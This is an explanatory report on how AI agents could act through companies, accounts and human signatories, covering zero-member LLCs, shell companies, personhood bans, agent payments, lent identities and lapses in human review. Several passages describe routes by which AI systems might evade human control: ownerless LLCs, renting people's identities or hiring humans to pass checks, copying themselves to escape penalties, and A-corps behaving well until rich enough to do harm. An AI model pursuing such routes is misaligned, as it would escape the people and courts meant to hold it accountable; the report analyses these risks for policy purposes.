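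The dispute over the fourth step may not matter much in practice, because the founder can find members who will not interfere. Bayern describes a founder who sets up two LLCs, makes each a member of the other and then leaves both. Each company then has a member, as the statute might require, but neither has a human member. Delaware law prevents a corporation from voting its own shares through a subsidiary it controls, but LLC statutes generally have no such rule.

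In another version, the founder pays 1,000 strangers a small sum each to become members. The operating agreement requires 990 of them to agree to any change, and the founder pays 20 to vote against everything, though 11 would be enough to block any change. In a simpler version, four friends who support the project could agree not to interfere with the software unless all four consent.

In his own short account of the idea (Oxford Law Blogs, 2019), Bayern makes the simpler point that one cooperative human is enough, since everybody accepts that an LLC can have a single member. But he points out elsewhere that a founder who stays on as the only member can normally rewrite the operating agreement and take the profits. The founder then has real power over the software, even if they never use it. A signatory requirement would limit an AI system more if it guaranteed that one human had this power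 than if it only required a name. But the LLC statutes let the founder give up this power by agreement, for instance by making the operating agreement almost impossible to amend.

LoPucki (2018), in *Algorithmic Entities*, extends the argument to most kinds of company in most countries. Where directors must be human, as in Delaware corporations, the software would presumably have to control the company through people who had agreed to follow it. LoPucki also thinks that no single government could stop this, because one permissive state would be enough to allow it. American states compete to register companies, a company can move to another state or country quickly, and other states generally govern a company's internal affairs by the law of the place where it is registered.

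Bayern sees the zero-member company as a fairly modest extension of business law, but LoPucki sees a serious danger. An algorithm that controlled a company could use the company's identity to trade and build up wealth, and could set up more companies for other algorithms. LoPucki expects such companies to do best in crime, because an algorithm cannot be arrested or deterred by punishment. In 2018 he had little evidence that software could earn money on its own. He cited programs that beat people at chess, Go and the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but winning these games does not require finding customers or handling their complaints.

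### How easily a company can hide who controls it

LoPucki's claim that governments cannot tell who controls the companies they register has stronger support. Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2014), in *Global Shell Games*, tested it by posing as consultants who wanted to set up a company confidentially. They sent more than 7,400 emails to over 3,700 company-formation firms in 182 countries. Under international standards, such firms should establish their customers' real identities, so the researchers counted a firm as compliant if it asked for certified proof of identity.

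Of the firms that replied, 48% did not ask for proper identification and 22% asked for no identity documents at all. An untraceable company was more than three times easier to obtain from firms in rich countries such as the United States and Britain than from firms in tax havens.

The researchers randomly varied the emails. Mentioning the international rules did not make firms more likely to follow them. Firms asked for certified documents less often when the sender offered extra money for confidentiality. They were less willing to reply to senders whose profile suggested terrorist financing, though some still offered these senders a company.

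The experiment measured how firms responded to an email, and the researchers did not buy the companies. It is also over a decade old, and several countries have tightened their rules since. But an AI system seeking a company closely resembles a customer who exists only as an email address, and it could cheaply send thousands of such messages and would need only a few careless replies.

It was also easy to register a British company with false details. In 2013 a businessman, Kevin Brewer, registered one at Companies House, the British registry, and listed Vince Cable, then business secretary, as a director without Cable's knowledge. Brewer said he had done it to show how lax the checks were. In 2018 he pleaded guilty to filing false information and had to pay more than £12,000 in a fine and costs. The government called his prosecution the first of its kind.

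Since 18 November 2025, new directors of British companies have had to verify their identity before registration, either through a government website or an authorised firm. The requirement also covers people with significant control over a company, such as those who own more than a quarter of its shares. Companies House expected six to seven million people to need verification. Existing directors have until November 2026 to comply, so it is too early to say how many false directors the checks have removed.

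The United States has instead relaxed its rules on disclosing who owns a company. From January 2024, the Corporate Transparency Act required most small companies to report their real owners to the Treasury. In March 2025, the Treasury exempted every company created in the United States. Only certain foreign companies still have to report, as Arbel and colleagues note.

The British identity checks should stop anyone from registering a director who does not exist, and make it much harder to register one who has not agreed to serve. They do not test whether the director makes any decisions. A nominee who passes the check could still approve everything an AI system suggests without reading it.

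Checking who makes a company's decisions would require different evidence, such as board papers, emails and the director's own answers to questions about a contract. Investigators usually gather this only after a company has failed, as they did with Barings. By then the company may have been trading for years. Identity checks still help because they let investigators find the director, and a nominee who knows this may be more reluctant to lend their name.

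### Denying AI systems legal personhood

Some American legislatures have tried to exclude AI systems from legal personhood. In 2022 Idaho enacted a statute under which artificial intelligence "shall not be granted personhood". Utah followed in 2024 with a law that forbids government bodies to grant or recognise legal personhood for artificial intelligence. Both laws also cover animals and parts of the natural environment, so they would rule out granting legal personhood to a river, as New Zealand did for the Whanganui.

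Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in September 2025, would bar AI systems from owning property and from serving as directors, officers or managers of companies. It would also make humans or companies responsible for any harm the systems cause. The bill went to the House's technology committee. It will lapse when the legislature's two-year term ends in December 2026 unless both chambers pass it first.

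Such laws have a reasonable purpose. If an AI system could own property and be sued, its developer or user might try to shift the blame for an accident onto the system, which might have no money. Denying it personhood keeps legal responsibility with people and companies, which courts already know how to deal with.

But the Idaho and Utah laws do not clearly affect Bayern's zero-member company. The legal person in his scheme is the LLC, which the state already recognises, and the software has no rights of its own. Ohio's ban on AI managers is more likely to affect it, since a court might decide that an operating agreement that defers to software makes the software a manager. The ban would not apply to a human manager who chose to follow the software's advice. It also would not necessarily apply to a company registered in another state, unless Ohio departed from the usual practice of leaving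 a company's internal affairs to the law of its home state.

Leibo and colleagues object to relying on human owners at all. An owner may die while an AI agent continues to earn enough to pay for its own servers, or may hide behind anonymous companies. An owner whom a court finds may argue that they neither controlled nor foresaw what the agent did. Ohio's bill tries to answer that argument by making someone responsible anyway, but it doesn't help when nobody can find the owner.

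Leibo and colleagues cite maritime law as a precedent for dealing with ownerless AI agents. When a ship causes damage and its owner is abroad or concealed, a court can arrest the ship and sell it to pay the victims. They suggest that courts could similarly seize an agent's money or shut down its software. The comparison is limited because an agent, unlike a ship, can be copied, so other copies might keep running after a court shuts one down.

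### Giving AI agents assets that courts can seize

When an agent does have an owner, Leibo and colleagues propose that the agent carry registered capital or insurance, which they call a "digital peculium". They base this on Roman law, which let owners give a slave a separate fund, called a *peculium*, to do business with. If the business went badly, the owner's liability was limited to the value of the fund.

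People could do business with such an agent without first tracing its owner. But if the fund also capped the owner's liability, as in Rome, the owner might take risks that could cost other people far more than the fund contained. Leibo and colleagues also warn that an agent could escape a penalty by copying itself and acquiring new credentials. They liken this to a "phoenix company", which owners set up to continue a business without its debts.

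Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, the "A-corp", owned by humans and run by AI systems. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. Its owners' names would be on record, and every legally effective act would need a digital certificate issued to the company. An AI manager holding the certificate could let a subordinate agent spend up to $100, for instance, but not sign a contract. The company could not escape liability by claiming that one of its agents had exceeded its role, because the law would treat anything done with its certificate as the company's own act.

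The owners would normally risk only what they had invested. Arbel and colleagues think this would encourage people to use A-corps, but do not expect voluntary use to be enough. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle cannot refuse to deal with an unregistered system, and a money launderer may prefer one. They would therefore eventually make A-corps compulsory for AI agents that act publicly.

Their main argument is that an A-corp's AI manager would have an incentive to be careful about which agents it trusted with the company's certificate. The manager, like almost any AI agent with a goal, would need money and computing power, which the A-corp would supply. An agent with different goals could waste the company's assets or incur a fine. A-corps that managed this badly would run out of money and close. Arbel and colleagues expect the survivors to pursue consistent goals and to obey the law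 when breaking it would cost them more than they gained.

This works only if the AI system's behaviour responds to the loss of money, whether or not the system feels fear or regret. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that if the system's aims differ from the owner's, the owner can pay out the assets as dividends and close the company, which gives the system less reason to protect the assets. They suggest that an owner might let a successful system use some of the assets for its own aims, as a kind of salary. That would give the system something to lose, but also money to spend on aims that no human had chosen.

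Another objection is that an A-corp might behave well until it was rich enough to do harm, and that owning assets would help it become that rich. Arbel and colleagues reply that courts could at least see its wealth and confiscate it, and that other A-corps would have reason to protect a legal order from which they profited. But confiscation works only while courts can enforce their rulings, and companies that profit from the legal order also have reason to lobby for changes to it.

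Arbel and colleagues respond to the worry that A-corps would gradually take over the economy by saying that humans would keep the vote and could tax A-corps or ban them from critical sectors. But LoPucki notes that American companies have a right to spend money on political campaigns. Arbel and colleagues leave the full list of an A-corp's powers to later policy, so legislators could withhold that right if the Constitution allowed it.

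Wyoming and Tennessee already recognise decentralised autonomous organisations, which are companies whose members govern them through software. Arbel and colleagues consider A-corps a modest step from these. But nobody has yet run an A-corp, so their account of how one would behave is a prediction.

An A-corp's owner would still be a human signatory, but the A-corp is designed to operate without the owner's continuous oversight. If an A-corp commissioned the footbridge, its owner might learn of the contract only after the AI manager had signed it. Arbel and colleagues want owners to answer for harm they could reasonably have prevented, but an owner who has agreed to leave decisions to the system will often be able to say they could not have prevented it.

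## Account holders and people hired to act for AI agents

Buying steel, renting a server, trading shares, publishing an app and hiring a freelancer nearly always require an account. The firm that provides the account usually knows the holder's name, or at least has payment card details from a bank that does. Account requirements therefore apply to far more of what an AI system might do than requirements for an engineer's seal or a sponsor's signature. The footbridge company, for example, signs one building contract but may make hundreds of payments during construction.

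Many firms rely on another company to verify their customers' identities. A cloud hosting company may ask a new customer for only an email address and a payment card, and trust the card's issuer to know who the customer is. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers verify their foreign customers' identities themselves.

### What a bank checks

American banks must identify their customers under section 326 of the USA PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed after the attacks of September 2001. FinCEN's *Interagency Interpretive Guidance on Customer Identification Program Requirements*, issued jointly by the Treasury's financial crimes office and the banking regulators, explains that the rule also covers savings associations and credit unions. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Customer identification program requirements for banks*, a bank proceeds roughly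 as follows:

1. Before opening the account, it collects the customer's name, address and identification number, and an individual's date of birth.
2. Within a reasonable time, it verifies who the customer is. For a person this may mean looking at a passport or driving licence, and for a company at its certificate of incorporation. The bank can also check the details against a credit agency or public database.
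3. If it still cannot form a reasonable belief that it knows the customer's true identity, it follows its own written procedures for refusing or closing the account and for reporting suspicions.
4. It keeps the identifying details for five years after the account closes.

According to FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, a manual for bank examiners, an individual with no street address can meet the address requirement by giving the address of a relative or another contact, and a company can give the address of a local office.

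The "customer" is whoever opens the account. American regulators originally proposed that banks also identify everyone with authority to sign on an account, but dropped this from the final rule in 2003. A bank now has to look into a company's signatories only if it cannot verify the company in the usual ways and considers the account risky enough. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, is stricter. Under the interpretive note to its Recommendation 10, banks should identify any person who claims to act for the customer and verify that the customer has authorised them. Software is not a person, so even this standard does not clearly require a bank to ask which AI system is making the payments.

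After the account opens, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Customer identification programs for banks, savings associations, credit unions* (2018) requires banks to understand the purpose of the relationship, monitor for suspicious transactions, and update customer information where the risk justifies it. This monitoring could catch an AI system that suddenly sent the footbridge company's money to an unfamiliar country, but would probably miss one that paid a steel supplier the usual amount, even if the system had chosen that supplier for reasons the company would have rejected.

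### Who answers for an agent's acts

The law generally attributes an automated system's actions in someone's account to the person using the system. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, a model law that every American state except New York has adopted, calls such a system an "electronic agent". Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a binding contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions". So if the footbridge company's AI system orders 40 tonnes of steel from a supplier's sales software without anyone reviewing the order, the company has to pay.

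The UNCITRAL Model Law on Automated Contracting, which the United Nations' trade law commission adopted in July 2024, reaches a similar result. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, it attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose. Under another article, the supplier could not rely on an order for 40,000 tonnes if the company could not reasonably have expected its system to place it and the supplier should have known that. The model law has legal force only in countries that enact it.

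Courts have reached much the same position without these statutes. In 2017 a fault on the Singapore cryptocurrency exchange Quoine caused a trading program to sell ether at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades, but in 2020 Singapore's Court of Appeal upheld the contracts. Because the programs could not know anything, the court looked to the knowledge of the person who had programmed them.

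Air Canada tried to avoid this kind of attribution by suggesting that its website's chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The chatbot had wrongly told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after flying. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia rejected the airline's suggestion and ordered it to pay Moffatt about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

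The supplier of an AI system may also be responsible. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) notes that an American court in *Mobley v Workday* allowed a claim that a company selling AI software to screen job applicants had acted as the employers' agent.

These rules make it hard for an account holder to blame the software, which gives the holder a reason to set spending limits. They do not require the holder to read an order before it goes out, and section 14 expressly provides for cases where nobody does. A company may not even know it has agents. Blycha and colleagues believe that most organisations now have staff using AI agents without approval, often without the directors' knowledge.

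### Amazon v. Perplexity

A firm may object to an AI system using a customer's account even when the customer allows it. Perplexity, an AI company, released a web browser called Comet in 2025 with an optional AI assistant that can shop for the user. When the user asks for a product on Amazon, the assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on what to do next.

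Amazon had told Perplexity before the release that its AI products were not allowed in the store. It particularly objected that the assistant did not identify itself in its user-agent string, the text a browser sends to tell a website what it is, which would have let Amazon block it. In November 2025 Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and California's equivalent. A district judge issued a preliminary injunction against Perplexity in March 2026.

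In August the Ninth Circuit lifted it in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (2026), a decision that depended on who had "accessed" Amazon's computers. The Act punishes "whoever" gains access without authorisation, and the judges read this to mean a person, so the assistant could not be the intruder. On the evidence so far, Perplexity was not the intruder either, because its servers never communicated directly with Amazon's. The customer had gained access, using the assistant as a tool. The judges also worried that Amazon's interpretation could make ordinary customers criminals for helping Perplexity to get in.

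The Ninth Circuit did not decide whether Perplexity might be liable for the assistant's acts under other laws, such as tort, or whether Perplexity could count as gaining access if it exercised more control. The court added in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* (Konnath, 2026) reports that Amazon asked the full court to reconsider. *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (MediaPost, 2026) reports that the request failed on 10 September.

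Amazon then relied more on contract. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September, accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. Amazon had also just blocked Muse, an AI assistant from Meta, citing the conditions of use that Amazon's customers accept. It complained that Muse did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had said when it launched Muse that the assistant can use stored passwords without seeing them.

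*Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that the district judge indicated at a November hearing that at least one claim, about tinkering by Perplexity's employees, might be viable. *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that in the latest ruling, which came by 1 December, the judge dismissed parts of the amended suit but let Amazon pursue its claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads. The ruling means only that those claims are legally plausible if Amazon's allegations are true. If Amazon can prove that Perplexity's own servers entered the store on those devices, the appeals court's main reason for treating the customer as the one who gained access would no longer apply.

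CNA's *Amazon rolls out text-based shopping through Alexa* describes how, in November, Amazon began offering some American customers an assistant that completes purchases by text message. Amazon's dispute with Perplexity is therefore over who controls the agent, not over AI shopping itself, and Amazon has a commercial interest in the answer. Under the appeals court's reasoning, the customer legally did the shopping even though Perplexity's servers worked out the steps, so an account holder's name reveals little about who makes the choices.

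### Payments tied to a cardholder

Card networks have started building schemes that would let shops see when an AI agent is buying. Mastercard announced Agent Pay and Visa announced Intelligent Commerce in April 2025. In both, the cardholder registers a card with an AI agent and proves their identity to the bank that issued the card, for example with a fingerprint. The network then replaces the card number with a token, a substitute number that works only for that agent and within limits the cardholder sets. A stolen token would therefore be of little use elsewhere.

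In October 2025 Visa added a protocol that lets an approved agent sign its requests cryptographically, so a shop can tell it from an unknown bot. The signature identifies the agent, as Amazon wanted Perplexity's user-agent string to do, and is much harder to fake.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025 with more than 60 partners, records what the buyer agreed to. A buyer who is present signs a "cart mandate" listing the exact goods and price. A buyer who will be away signs an "intent mandate" in advance, such as an instruction to buy concert tickets when they go on sale, up to a certain price. In March 2026 Mastercard and Google introduced Verifiable Intent, a signed record linking a cardholder's identity and instructions to the resulting purchase.

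These records would help a bank decide who should pay for a mistaken purchase. A cart mandate also gives the cardholder a real chance to refuse, but an intent mandate lets the agent choose anything that fits the instructions. The footbridge company's buyer might authorise "bolts that meet the specification, under $20,000" and never learn which suppliers the agent had ruled out. American law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit card use to $50, but it is unsettled whether that limit applies when an agent the cardholder set up makes a purchase that exceeds its instructions. The schemes were still small at the end of 2025, when Visa reported that agents had completed hundreds of transactions.

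A cryptocurrency wallet does not need an identified holder. It consists of a pair of cryptographic keys, which software can generate, and whoever has the private key can spend the money. In May 2025 the American exchange Coinbase launched x402, a protocol that lets software pay websites in cryptocurrency without opening an account. An AI system with its own wallet could use x402 to buy data or computing power.

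Such a wallet still has practical limits. Exchanges in most large economies must identify customers who want to turn cryptocurrency into ordinary money, and the companies that issue the main dollar-backed coins can freeze those coins. A steel merchant will probably want a bank transfer from a named company. The easiest way around these limits is to find a person who already has an account.

### The market for lent identities

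Criminals have long paid people for the use of their accounts. A money mule receives stolen money into an account in their own name and passes it on, usually for a cut. In a 2023 operation, Europol, the European Union's police agency, and its partners identified 10,759 money mules and 474 recruiters, and made 1,013 arrests. These figures cover only the people found in one campaign, not the total number of mules, but they show that thousands of genuine account holders will let somebody else use their names.

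North Korea's remote workers show more closely what an AI system might need. Thousands have taken computing jobs at foreign companies under false identities to earn money for the government. An American company will usually mail a new employee a laptop and expect it to connect from inside the country, so the workers pay Americans to keep the laptops at home and install software that lets the workers control them from abroad. Christina Chapman hosted such laptops at her house in Arizona. According to the US Justice Department, the scheme used 68 stolen identities, reached 309 American businesses and earned more than $17 million. In July 2025 a judge sentenced her to 102 months in prison.

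Other Americans lent their own names. Minh Phuong Ngoc Vong of Maryland got jobs at 13 companies, which paid him more than $970,000 between 2021 and 2024 for software work that somebody in China did. One employer interviewed him by video and checked his driving licence and passport, which were genuine. A bank that made the same document checks would have had no more reason to reject him than the employer did. Vong was sentenced to 15 months in December 2025.

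People can be hired to lend their names for little money. In November 2025 the Justice Department announced guilty pleas from three men who had lent their identities to overseas workers and hosted their laptops. Two of the men appeared in person for employers' drug tests. Employers paid about $1.28 million in salaries, and the three men kept at least $51,397, $4,500 and $3,450, amounts that add up to less than 5% of the total. One of the men was serving in the US Army at the time, so even people with a lot to lose may take the risk.

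Some people also supply identities in bulk, such as Oleksandr Didenko, a Ukrainian who ran a website that provided them to overseas workers. He managed as many as 871 identities and helped workers get jobs at 40 American companies. He was sentenced to five years in prison in February 2026.

These cases support the proxy claim better than most of the evidence from patents or engineering, because employers checked who they were hiring and still did not know who was doing the work. They don't prove that an AI system could run such a scheme. People recruited the lenders, and prosecutors had other people to pursue when the schemes failed. The cases also come from investigations that succeeded, so they may be misleading about how often lenders get caught.

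### People hired by AI agents

An AI system may also need a person for a physical task, such as photographing the footbridge site or collecting a parcel. Krook warned that an agent could recruit people through online labour platforms. Soon afterwards, in February 2026, two software developers, Alexander Liteplo and Patricia Tani, launched RentAHuman, a website where people list their skills, location and hourly rate so that AI agents can book them. Agents can search the listings and post jobs through a software connection, and can pay in cryptocurrency.

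The site claimed tens of thousands of sign-ups within days, and newspapers around the world covered it. The sign-ups came from people seeking work, so they don't measure how much work agents offer. Reece Rogers, a reporter for *Wired*, offered himself for $20 an hour and then for $5. He earned nothing in two days, and the few jobs he found were mostly publicity for AI start-ups. One job, delivering flowers to the AI company Anthropic, turned out to be a marketing stunt.

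Mehta (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, examined what employers asked for in 303 job postings on the site. Of these, 99 came through the software connections that agents use, though people may have been directing some of those. Most of the rest presumably came from people using the website themselves. Some postings sought help with impersonation, getting past identity checks or manipulating social media, at a median price of $25 per worker. Simple screening rules flagged 52 of the postings with one false alarm, but the site was not using them.

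In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by having them run businesses, let a version of Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent chose the stock, set the prices and asked Andon's staff to fill the shelves. It gave too many discounts and sold metal cubes at a loss, and the shop's assets fell from $1,000 to less than $800 in about a month.

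In 2026 Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco, with a three-year lease and a budget of $100,000, and put an agent called Luna in charge. Luna advertised for staff, interviewed applicants by phone and chose two people, but Andon Labs formally employs them and guarantees their wages. The company also opened a café in Stockholm under another agent, Mona. The Associated Press reported in May that the café had sold more than $5,700 worth of food and drink since mid-April and had less than $5,000 left from a budget of more than $21,000, much of which had been spent on setting up.

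AI agents have chosen real employees, but only where a company holds the lease, supplies the money and is the legal employer. American law requires every employer to complete Form I-9, on which someone must attest, under penalty of perjury, that they examined the new worker's identity documents. An agent cannot sign the form, but the person who does need not have helped choose the worker. Freelancers on a site like RentAHuman are generally not employees, so the form does not apply to them. They may never find out whether the customer was a person, a company or an AI system, or what the job was for.

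### Registering the agents

Several scholars want to identify agents themselves as well as account holders. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) discusses whether agents should need a legal identity and have to register before taking part in markets, much as companies do. Blycha and colleagues propose a registry that ties each agent to one or more identified legal persons. Software would check each of the agent's acts against digital legal documents that set out its authority, and the responsible person could revoke that authority. Blycha and colleagues argue that existing technical protocols can establish that an agent exists and has permission to use a system, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether that permission was valid.

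Arbel and colleagues call this link between an agent's action and a human "thin identity", and compare it to the identification rules for banks. They use a story set in 2030 to illustrate how hard the link could be to establish. A man lets an AI assistant improve his internet connection. It makes 17 copies of itself and consults agents from other companies, and three months later the FBI arrives because his network has been connecting through a defence contractor's. By then some of the agents no longer exist, and the records of the rest don't show which agent made the decision. A register listing only the original assistant would lead investigators to the man, who knew almost nothing about what had happened, but not to the company whose agent had caused the problem.

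Leibo and colleagues suggest that an agent's identity could instead be a cryptographic address, which needs no central authority and could outlast the agent's owner. A supplier could use the address to check whether the same agent had paid its bills before. But the address would not show whom to sue, and a badly behaved agent could create a new address.

Registration could also harm privacy. If each agent carried its owner's name, every shop and website it visited could record what that person read and bought. A registry could reduce this risk by giving each agent a number and releasing the owner's name only under a court order. The registry would still hold a list of who uses which agents, which governments and thieves would have reasons to want.

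The cost would depend on what counts as an agent. A bank could afford to register one that moves millions of dollars. Registering every temporary copy an assistant creates to compare the prices of bolts would be absurd, but exempting short-lived copies would leave a gap in the kind of case that Arbel and colleagues describe. Compulsory labels would also make it easier for a large platform to exclude competitors' agents, as Amazon has tried to do.

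The biggest difficulty is with agents whose owners don't register them, since anyone can download a capable open-weight model and run it on their own computer. Blycha and colleagues list participants outside the framework among its limits, and worry about unregistered agents that can copy themselves. A registry would therefore work mainly by getting banks, shops and hosting companies to refuse unregistered agents. That could hinder an unregistered agent that identified itself as an AI agent. But one operating a person's account through an ordinary browser might look just like that person, who might be taking a fee for the use of the account.

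## How closely signatories review what they sign

A signatory can catch a fault in an AI system's work only by examining it. Most signatory requirements leave no record of whether anyone did, because a signature doesn't show how much review preceded it. Evidence of what people do before they sign has come mainly from lawsuits, company records and experiments.

### Foreclosure affidavits

In many American states, a lender needs a court's approval to foreclose on a home (seize and sell it because the owner has stopped paying). To win without a trial, the lender files an affidavit, a sworn statement by someone who knows the loan records. In 2010 homeowners' lawyers discovered that a few employees were signing these in bulk. The Congressional Research Service's *“Robo-Signing” and Other Alleged Documentation Problems* reports that employees of GMAC Mortgage, J.P. Morgan Chase and Wells Fargo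 were among those questioned about the practice.

Jeffrey Stephan led the GMAC team that prepared the documents. According to the Maine District Court's *Oral deposition of Jeffrey D. Stephan* (2010), he signed 6,000 to 8,000 a month, or about 400 a day, which left at most 72 seconds for each in an eight-hour day. He compared the main figures with GMAC's computer system, looked at the borrower's name and made sure that he himself had authority to sign. He did not read the other paragraphs or inspect the exhibits, although the affidavits stated that true copies were attached. He relied on GMAC's outside lawyers to ensure the documents were accurate, and those lawyers then gave the courts his oath as evidence of that accuracy. ProPublica reported that Beth Ann Cottrell, a Chase employee, testified that she had "personal knowledge that my staff has personal knowledge".

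GMAC called this a procedural error. In a statement reprinted in National Mortgage Professional's *GMAC Apologizes for Actions of Robo-Signer* (2010), the company said its review had found no factual misstatements about loan balances, missed payments or the validity of the mortgages. It also said it had retrained its signers and substantially increased their number.

However, the affidavit that led to Stephan's testimony did have substantive faults. In *Federal National Mortgage Ass'n v. Bradbury* (2011), Justice Levy of Maine's highest court pointed out that the affidavit omitted an agreement changing the terms of the loan. It also dated GMAC's transfer of the mortgage to another lender, Fannie Mae, a month before GMAC signed that agreement as the lender, so either the date was wrong or the agreement was ineffective. Stephan could have compared all the figures correctly and still missed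 both problems.

Levy was dissenting. The majority called the affidavit "a disturbing example of a reprehensible practice" but upheld a penalty of $23,779.36, which covered some of the homeowner's legal costs. Levy wanted the trial court to consider holding the companies in contempt, partly because a Florida court had already sanctioned GMAC for the same practice in 2006, three years before Stephan signed this affidavit.

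A much larger penalty followed in February 2012. The US housing department's *Federal Government and State Attorneys General Reach $25 Billion Agreement* (2012) announced that the five largest mortgage servicers, including GMAC's parent company, had agreed to a $25 billion settlement and new standards for handling foreclosures. An independent monitor could fine them up to $1 million per violation, or $5 million for some repeated ones. The sum also covered other abuses, such as deceiving borrowers who asked for easier terms, so it does not show what careless signing alone would have cost. By then, HousingWire reported, GMAC's parent had told Congress that a team independent of the foreclosure department would review every case in the week before a sale.

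The practice came to light after Thomas Cox, a retired lawyer representing a Maine homeowner for free, found Stephan's name on several documents and became suspicious, according to ABA Journal. Most homeowners facing foreclosure had no lawyer to check their documents.

### Claim denials at Cigna

Many states require a doctor to review a claim before a health insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna could reject such claims without opening the patient's file, using a system called PxDx. The system compares each treatment with the patient's diagnosis and flags combinations that Cigna does not accept. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors used it to deny more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

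Cigna replied that it uses the technology to check the coding of standard, low-cost procedures and to pay doctors faster. This defence is partly reasonable, because if a plan never covers a particular test for a particular diagnosis, reading the file will rarely change the decision. But in those cases the doctor's sign-off adds almost nothing, and a doctor is required because some files contain a good argument for an exception.

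Two customers, Suzanne Kisting-Leung and Ayesha Smiley, sued Cigna in California. According to The Hospitalist, they alleged that Cigna had not given members' claims the "thorough, fair, and objective" review that state rules require. Cigna called the suit "highly questionable". In March 2025 a federal judge dismissed parts of the suit and let other parts go ahead, without deciding whether Cigna had broken the law.

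Few patients contest a denial. PBS cites federal data showing that insurers issued more than 49 million denials in 2021 and that customers appealed about 0.2% of them. If a doctor approves a wrong denial, the patient will usually pay the bill, and the insurer will never learn of the mistake.

### Lawyers and invented citations

The citations in a court filing are unusually easy to check. A lawyer with a legal database can find out in a minute or two whether a cited case exists. The lawyer who signs the filing is responsible for it, and the opposing lawyer has a strong incentive to look for mistakes.

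In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York lawyer, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT to research an airline passenger's injury claim. It produced six fake cases, which he cited in a filing. Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that federal court, so a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the filing for him without looking up any of the cases. The airline's lawyers could not find them. Judge Kevin Castel fined the two men and their firm $5,000, mainly because they had kept defending the citations after the court questioned them.

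In *Ayinde v Haringey* (2025), the High Court in London considered two cases in which lawyers had relied on fictitious citations. In one, a barrister had cited five cases that did not exist. She denied using AI, but the judges concluded that she had either used it or made up the cases deliberately. She and the law centre that instructed her had already been ordered to pay £2,000 each. In the other, 18 of the 45 cases cited were fictitious. The client had found them with AI tools, and his solicitor had relied on the client's research. The judges referred the lawyers to their regulators and warned that future offenders could face prosecution for contempt of court.

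After *Mata*, the programmer Simon Willison expected the publicity to "inoculate" other lawyers. In a May 2025 blog post, he called that expectation naive. By then, the French lawyer Damien Charlotin was keeping a public list of such cases. The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content* put the list at 129 cases that month. The legal software company Vaquill (2026) reported that the list had 2,184 cases by 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them American.

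The count has grown seventeenfold in under a year and a half, but this doesn't show how much more careless lawyers have become, because more people use AI, judges now know what to look for, and the list includes people who represented themselves. Charlotin mostly limits *AI Hallucination Cases* to cases in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on invented material. Nobody knows how many lawyers used AI, found an invented case and deleted it before filing, so the list cannot show what share of errors gets past the signatory.

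Lawyers sometimes file briefs that cite invented cases, even though the citations are easy to check and the lawyers must sign the briefs themselves. Light penalties may be part of the reason. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a judge who fined a lawyer $1,000 and sent him on a three-hour course, but still granted part of his motion. Charlotin told AFP that some lawyers win despite the invented cases because their clients were in the right.

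Specialised software helps only partly. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a finding that even research tools that retrieve real legal documents produced false information 17% to 33% of the time. It also mentions a new court rule requiring filers to verify that every authority exists and is cited accurately. Lawyers already had that duty, but an explicit rule makes it harder to plead ignorance.

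### Experiments on people who approve AI output

Scandals show how badly review can go, but not how often. Experiments can measure that, because the researchers know which recommendations are wrong.

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents. Some restricted decisions made solely by algorithms, some required officials to keep their discretion, and the strictest required "meaningful" human involvement. Its author, Ben Green, compared the policies with research on how people use algorithms and concluded that most of the evidence suggests people cannot reliably do what any of the three approaches expects. The review predates ChatGPT, but later experiments have often supported his conclusion.

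In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a course on using AI. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. These doctors scored 73% on average, against 85% for the others. Both groups had sound advice on the other three cases, so most of the gap probably came from the cases with planted errors. The doctors given those errors clearly did not accept all of them, or their scores would have been much lower. The sample was small, and the doctors had no patient to examine.

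Experienced reviewers seem to catch more of an AI system's errors, but they still miss many. In a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every experience level classified about 80% of the mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced classified about 20% correctly and the most experienced about 45%.

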